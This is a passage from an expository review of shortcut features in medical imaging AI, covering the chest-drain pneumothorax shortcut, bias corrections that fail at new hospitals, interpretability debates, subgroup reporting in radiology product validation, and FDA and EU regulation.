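The methods above require someone to identify the cue or at least the region where the evidence should be. Fel and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, tested whether a language model could do this for the chest-drain shortcut. They used 1,152 CheXpert radiographs, each from a different patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The test set had 100 patients, with 25 for each combination of drain and disease. They also had a validation set of the same size and composition for choosing settings.

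The diagnostic model was a weighted sum of 768 activations from RAD-DINO, a frozen foundation model for radiographs. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations and selected the 120 features that best separated radiographs with a pneumothorax from those without.

A language-model agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then examined each of the 120 features using the five training radiographs that activated that feature most strongly, with the active areas marked. It described each feature in a phrase and scored from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue rather than evidence of a pneumothorax. The agent had no drain labels, and its instructions did not mention drains. It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more, and its descriptions of them mentioned chest drains, electrode leads, text printed on the image and the black border.

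In a separate run, the agent was told that every pneumothorax in the training data came with a drain, and was asked to find tubes. It selected 24 features, 18 of which were among the 38.

To turn the selected features into directions, the researchers used 600 radiographs, 150 for each combination of drain and disease. They ranked the radiographs by how strongly each one activated these features. Then, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax, they paired the top 40% with the bottom 40% and discarded the rest. Averaging the differences within the 240 pairs gave one direction. Further directions captured the main ways the differences varied from pair to pair, perhaps because drains enter from different sides and at different angles. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one.

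| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3% |
| On data balanced for drain and disease | 56.0% |
| With a direction calculated from drain labels | Most of the gap to balanced training closed |
| With a penalty on the agent's directions | Equal to or above balanced training in several settings |

Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. At an accuracy of 56%, the standard error for a single group is about 10 points, so a small lead over balanced training could easily be chance. The improvement over ordinary training is larger, but all the methods were tested on the same 100 patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fel and colleagues developed the penalty they tested, and nobody has independently replicated the result.

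The reference of 56.0% is low, given that a coin toss would average 50% in each group. The penalty matched balanced training, so it recovered about as much as this small, frozen setup allowed, but the result is still far from what a hospital needs.

The experiment also used more information about drains than the agent did. The researchers needed drain labels to assemble the 600 balanced radiographs, half of which contradicted the cue. They chose the penalty strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which also requires drain labels. A hospital with 600 such radiographs could retrain the last layer on them instead. A stricter test would withhold drain labels from the researchers until they had finished training.

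Chest drains are a well-known shortcut, and a language model can recognise a drain and explain why it is not evidence of disease. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can do some of the sorting of features that have names. But an agent that sees five images of a texture nobody has described has no obvious way to tell whether the texture comes from the scanner or the disease.

### Whether corrections carry over to new hospitals

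A correction may also stop working when a network moves to another hospital. In the largest study of this problem, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. The networks covered four diagnostic labels, four patient characteristics (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, including ordinary training, rebalancing, group DRO and adversarial removal of the characteristic from the representation.

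The team measured a network's fairness by comparing how often it missed disease in two groups of patients. When detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap on new patients from MIMIC-CXR while keeping a similar AUC.

They then tested the networks on radiographs from five other collections. Networks with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were not reliably fairer elsewhere. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of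 the 16 combinations of label and characteristic, and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

Moving a model to a new hospital can create a gap between groups by increasing errors more for one group than for another. One network trained on CheXpert wrongly reported "no finding" about equally often for sick men and sick women. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men.

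Among networks with a good AUC on data from the source they were trained on, choosing the one whose representation contained the least information about the characteristic led to smaller gaps between groups on data from other sources than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original source. Adversarial training also did better on average than the other methods. These averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, label and characteristic. The reported p-values are as low as $10^{-117}$, but they appear to come from resampling these 42 results 1,000 times, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

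Later studies have tested these findings only in part. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) examined networks that outline the heart in MRI scans. Showing the networks more examples from the underrepresented group reduced the performance gap on scans from the original source, but not on scans from other sources. The researchers consider this consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings. However, the uncorrected network had no significant gap on the scans from other sources, so there was little to correct.

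Earlier work had traced most of the difference between ethnic groups in these scans to areas outside the heart, so the researchers tried a more specific remedy, cropping the images around the heart before outlining it. This did improve performance on the external scans for both groups. Unlike adding examples, cropping depended on knowing the source of the problem.

*From Detection to Mitigation*, the chest X-ray study that used XGBoost, had a more encouraging result. It reports that combining the new last layer with active learning, which selects the most informative images for further training, reduced bias the most, both on data like the training data and on data from another source. The study used only two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC, so it does not contradict the finding that corrections often fail across a wider range of hospitals.

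Tests in routine care are rarer still. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of networks that identify standard views of a fetus. Only 27 tested the network on data from a centre that had supplied no training data, and in those tests accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and none reported a prospectively validated correction for bias, meaning one tested on patients followed from the start of the study.

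### When the feature carries real information about disease

Some features are partly a shortcut and partly a sign of disease. Age is an example, because older patients are more likely to have an enlarged heart. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong when researchers remove all information about a characteristic like age.

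If the representation has the same distribution in two groups, the network must flag the same share of patients in both. But suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have a disease. A network that flags 20% of each group misses at least 10 of every 100 older patients and raises at least 10 false alarms per 100 younger ones. In general, if $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the disease rates in the two groups, the error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ satisfy

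$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

A less drastic option is to make the distributions equal only among patients with the same diagnosis. The network can then flag more older patients, because more of them are ill, while making errors at the same rate in both groups. This can still remove real information. If older patients tend to have more severe disease, the network has to represent a severe case in an older patient the same way as a milder case in a younger one.

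Parikh and colleagues tested both options on CheXpert after removing half of the women with each disease, so that disease rates differed between the sexes. In the table, the error gap is the difference in error rates between men and women. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the scores are above or below the actual disease rate. For example, if the average score is 20% for both sexes but 25% of men and 15% of women are ill, the scores are 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women, so the gap is 0.10.

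| Training | AUC for the disease | AUC for reading sex from the representation | Error gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs: ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Same distribution for both sexes | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Same distribution within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart: ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Same distribution for both sexes | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
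| Same distribution within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Removing most of the information about sex lowered AUC by only 0.01 and made the error rates more equal. But it worsened calibration, which matters if a doctor reads a score of 20% as a 20% risk. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the label "no finding", where networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

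Performance fell much more in some of the team's experiments with tabular data. On one Dutch dataset, giving both groups the same distribution lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the error gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Sex could still be partly read from the CheXpert networks, so removing it completely might have reduced performance more there as well.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that networks containing the least demographic information were the fairest at new hospitals. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to remove this information helped because they were incomplete. Ordinary networks encode more about a patient's sex than the diagnosis requires, and removing the excess may help without destroying much information about disease. Parikh and colleagues recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions.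 Yang and colleagues similarly argue that if a characteristic is a cause of the disease, a model's reliance on it should match the size of its true effect. The exact size of that effect is unknown for most diseases.

Changes in disease rates may also explain some of the failures at new hospitals. Parikh and colleagues prove that if only disease rates change, distributions that were equal within each diagnosis stay equal, while distributions that were equal overall generally do not. Hospitals also differ in how they produce their images, which the proof does not cover.

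Researchers who remove an unnamed feature may not know whether it is a shortcut or a sign of disease. The tumour-fat pattern in colorectal cancer could have looked like a shortcut at first, because fat is not cancer and no textbook listed the pattern as a warning sign. An agent that scored features against existing medical knowledge might have marked it as spurious, and a penalty for using it would then have trained the network to ignore a real predictor of death. Testing the feature in other patients, as researchers later did, would have been a safer first step.

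## Whether a diagnostic model must be understood before it is used

A hospital may not know whether an unnamed feature is a shortcut or a sign of disease, but it still has to decide whether to use the network that relies on it. Some researchers and philosophers think good test results are enough to justify using it. Others think doctors should not base serious decisions on a model nobody can understand.

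### The case for relying on test results

One argument against requiring understanding is that medicine already uses treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also acted on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies, which remove the breast along with chest muscle and lymph nodes, because they believed that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. In later trials, patients survived about as long after smaller operations.

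The next premise is that tests, not explanations, justify the use of such treatments. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this to software. They argue that if an algorithm for calculating chemotherapy doses gives trustworthy results most of the time, doctors are justified in believing its next result. The evidence can come from comparisons with known answers, checks on whether a result depends on the model's simplifications, past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

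Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining an opaque algorithm only moves the problem to the explanation. If a second program draws a heat map to show how the first one works, someone has to establish that the second program is right. This is a good objection to explanations that people accept without checking, but it is weaker when someone can test the explanation by editing the image. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent, since they write that their account does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

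Critics add that explanations can make doctors overconfident. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes an article by Babic and colleagues, who use "ersatz understanding" to mean the false impression that an after-the-fact explanation has made a model clearer. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi. In her research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from AI, but such advice influenced their decisions just as much as other advice. She also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when it was hidden. Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit models, not to reassure the doctors who use them.

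Some researchers defend explanations, including Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and a model more accurate together. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 tumours. An opaque model flags 15 of them, but she distrusts it and accepts only 40% of its warnings, so she catches six. A model she can follow flags only 12, but she accepts 75% of its warnings and catches nine, so the less accurate model helps more patients. The experiments Ghassemi described suggest that doctors may not behave this way.

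Durán and Jongsma distinguish between believing a result and acting on it, so they don't go as far as concluding that accuracy is enough. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction alone isn't enough to decide which doctor is right.

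### When test results stop applying

Last year's test results are a guide to how a model will perform on next year's patients only if the feature it relies on stays linked to the disease. The comparison with aspirin is weak here because a manufacturer can keep the tablets the same, and a randomised trial can show that aspirin causes the relief. An ordinary validation study shows only that a model's scores were correlated with the disease in the patients studied, whose images depended on particular scanners, software and staff.

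If people can name a feature that a network relies on, they can often predict when the network will fail. A hospital that knows its network relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax can expect more missed cases if its doctors start treating small pneumothoraces without drains. Staff do not know which changes matter when the feature has no name. A computer can still track how strongly the feature is active, and a sudden shift would be a warning, but the measurement alone would not show whether the shift came from, for example, a new scanner or a change in the patients.

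The hospital can also keep checking the model's accuracy. Suppose a software update lowers sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The hospital needs about 50 confirmed cases of the disease to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop with an ordinary one-sided statistical test. If it confirms five a week, that takes ten weeks, and the model misses seven or eight more patients in that time than it would have before the update. To count the misses, the hospital also has to find out which patients with low scores were ill.

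Acting on a model's prediction can make the prediction wrong. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more intensively. A doctor who sent them home because of their low risk scores would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. The pattern could hold at every hospital with similar practices, so testing the models' predictions at more hospitals would not have exposed the danger.

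Researchers noticed this problem because "asthma" was a named variable. If a network had detected signs of asthma in a radiograph through an unnamed feature, nobody could have spotted the mistake by reading a list of inputs. Defenders of testing can reply that the models accurately predicted deaths under existing treatment, and that the mistake would be to use them to decide who needs treatment. A trial of that use could reveal the harm without anyone understanding the model, but only after some patients had received worse care, unless the researchers had other safeguards.

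### Models designed to be understood

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against relying on opaque models, even with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matches a model's predictions in 90% of cases is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and even one that always matches may use different features from the model. Rudin recommends models that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a score with a few terms.

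She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results and correcting the data led to larger improvements. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but argues that some forms of it need not reduce accuracy.

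One of her methods chooses the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of wrong answers} + \lambda \times \text{number of terms}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the method keeps a term only if it corrects at least 1% of the answers. In the earlier example of a hundred weak cues, the known sign easily qualifies, but adding one weak cue to it improves accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Adding all hundred would reduce the error rate from 16% to 8%, a gain of 0.08, but would raise the penalty by 1, so the method leaves them out. If prediction depends on many weak cues like these, with no simpler description, a short model misdiagnoses twice as many patients as one that uses them all.

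Rudin answers this kind of worry by arguing that an interpretable model might also find a pattern that is important enough for an opaque model to exploit. The tumour-fat pattern supports her argument, since pathologists can score it under a microscope. The evidence from mammograms is mixed, because AsymMirai, a simpler model that compares the two breasts, came close to Mirai's performance but did not match it.

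Her proposed rule for high-stakes decisions would ban an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well, so it would not rule out Mirai on this evidence. Under a weaker proposal, anyone introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing an interpretable model.

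### Unnamed information in named concepts

One interpretable model for images is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues tested on knee X-rays and bird photographs in 2020. A network first scores named concepts, and a second step calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. A doctor can read the scores and correct any that look wrong.

The scores can include information that their names don't describe. Suppose a network scores two signs of a pleural effusion from 0 to 1: the hidden corner at the base of the lung and the curved upper edge of the fluid. During training, it learns to raise the first score by 0.05 and lower the second by 0.05 whenever it detects a drain. The last step calculates $z = 32c_{\text{corner}} - 28c_{\text{edge}} - 2$ from these scores.

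| Both signs | Drain | Corner score | Edge score | Effusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Present | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Present | Yes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

For a patient with a drain but no fluid, the network correctly scores both signs as absent but still gives effusion a score of 0.80. Researchers call this concept leakage. It can arise when a network is trained on the concepts and the diagnosis together, because training penalizes small shifts in the concept scores only slightly, and those shifts can improve the diagnosis.

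In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The only concepts were whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. From the scores for those two concepts, a model could still predict better than chance whether other digits were odd or even.

In the effusion example, the large negative weight on a sign of fluid should make an auditor suspicious. Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 before the last step would remove the drain's influence, but it would also discard information about the network's confidence. Rounding doesn't help if the drain pushes the corner score above 0.5 when the corner is visible. The name "hidden corner" would then be wrong for those patients, and an auditor could discover this only by comparing the scores with the images.

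Rudin also recommends models that base their predictions on earlier cases. Such a model might justify a diagnosis by showing a similar patch from another patient's scan. But if the model uses a neural network's activations to measure similarity, the two patches may match because of a texture that the doctor doesn't notice.

### Twenty hospitals or one

A model might detect effusions accurately at twenty hospitals through a feature nobody can identify. If the hospitals were a random sample, the model probably fails at no more than 14% of all hospitals, because a model with a 14% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of succeeding at all twenty. If the model had been tested at only one hospital and succeeded, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 95%.

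The twenty hospitals may be less varied than they seem. If the feature depends on the make of scanner and all twenty use one of two makes, the results amount to two independent tests, and the limit rises to 78%. Nobody can tell whether this is so without knowing what the feature depends on, though records of each hospital's equipment would help. Testing at many hospitals also reveals little about how later changes would affect the model, such as an update that one manufacturer sends to all its customers.

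A model might be accurate at one hospital and rely only on the hidden corner and the curved edge of the fluid. Doctors know why fluid produces these signs, so they have reason to expect them at other hospitals. They can also predict that the model could miss effusions in bedridden patients, because when a patient lies flat, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and the corner may stay visible. But doctors can't tell from the signs alone whether the model measures them correctly on another scanner, or whether its threshold suits another hospital's patients.

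A hospital similar to the twenty has better grounds for using the model with the unnamed feature than the one with named signs, provided it keeps checking the results. The model with named signs needs testing at other hospitals first, although its users know which patients and conditions to test. A hospital can therefore use a model it does not understand, but it needs more varied tests beforehand and closer monitoring afterwards. The case for either model would be stronger if its features passed the tests for a real marker, such as whether they add information to known variables.

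### What published tests report

Hospitals often cannot find the evidence that this approach requires. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products for results by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. Only 77 studies (14%) reported both how many patients were in each subgroup and how well the product performed for them, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup performance, and reporting was not significantly linked to manufacturer funding.

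An overall figure can hide a large gap. In studies of one widely tested chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients. Suppose 47 of 100 patients with the disease are women. If all 16 missed cases are women, the product detects 31 of the 47, a sensitivity of 66%. Walston and colleagues express the lower limit as

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

where $S$ is the overall sensitivity and $x$ is the subgroup's share. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, an overall sensitivity of 84% is compatible with missing every case. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of what the product does. They also assume that a group's share of all patients equals its share of patients with the disease.

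Even studies that record the subgroups may be too small to compare them. The team calculated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets probably had too few patients to compare men and women. The review covers publications found by November 2024, and a single author did the search. Manufacturers may also have tested subgroups without publishing the results, so the review shows only what hospitals can read.

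Reporting a model's performance separately for each type of scanner would be more useful for detecting some unnamed features than reporting it by age or sex. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covered products approved in Japan, found only three products (15%) with performance reported by scanner manufacturer. One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. None of the package inserts gave results for individual hospitals, and no product reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

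Evidence about patients' health is also scarce. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients, and almost all excluded children. The article also describes the MIT Critical Data team's proposal to test devices on varied data before clearance, then in at least 500 patients in routine care, and finally in trials of at least 2,000 patients that measure outcomes. If 10% of 500 patients have a disease, the study includes only 50 cases. At a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so most comparisons between subgroups would have to wait for the larger trials.

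### What regulators ask for

Walston and colleagues explain that authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or the European CE mark, means that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for every subgroup. Manufacturers don't have to publish their submitted evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe the data behind a model, explain its limitations to users and report its performance for relevant subgroups. The FDA can also approve planned changes to a model in advance, so that the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each one. Because of underspecification, an updated model could be just as accurate on the usual test data but rely on different features. If the plan requires testing only average accuracy, the manufacturer could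 miss this difference.

The EU AI Act treats a medical AI product as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Manufacturers of high-risk products must examine their data for biases that could affect health or safety and give users enough information to interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the product performs for the groups of people it is meant to be used on.

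These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month. Neither the FDA's draft guidance nor the Act requires a manufacturer to name every feature a network relies on.
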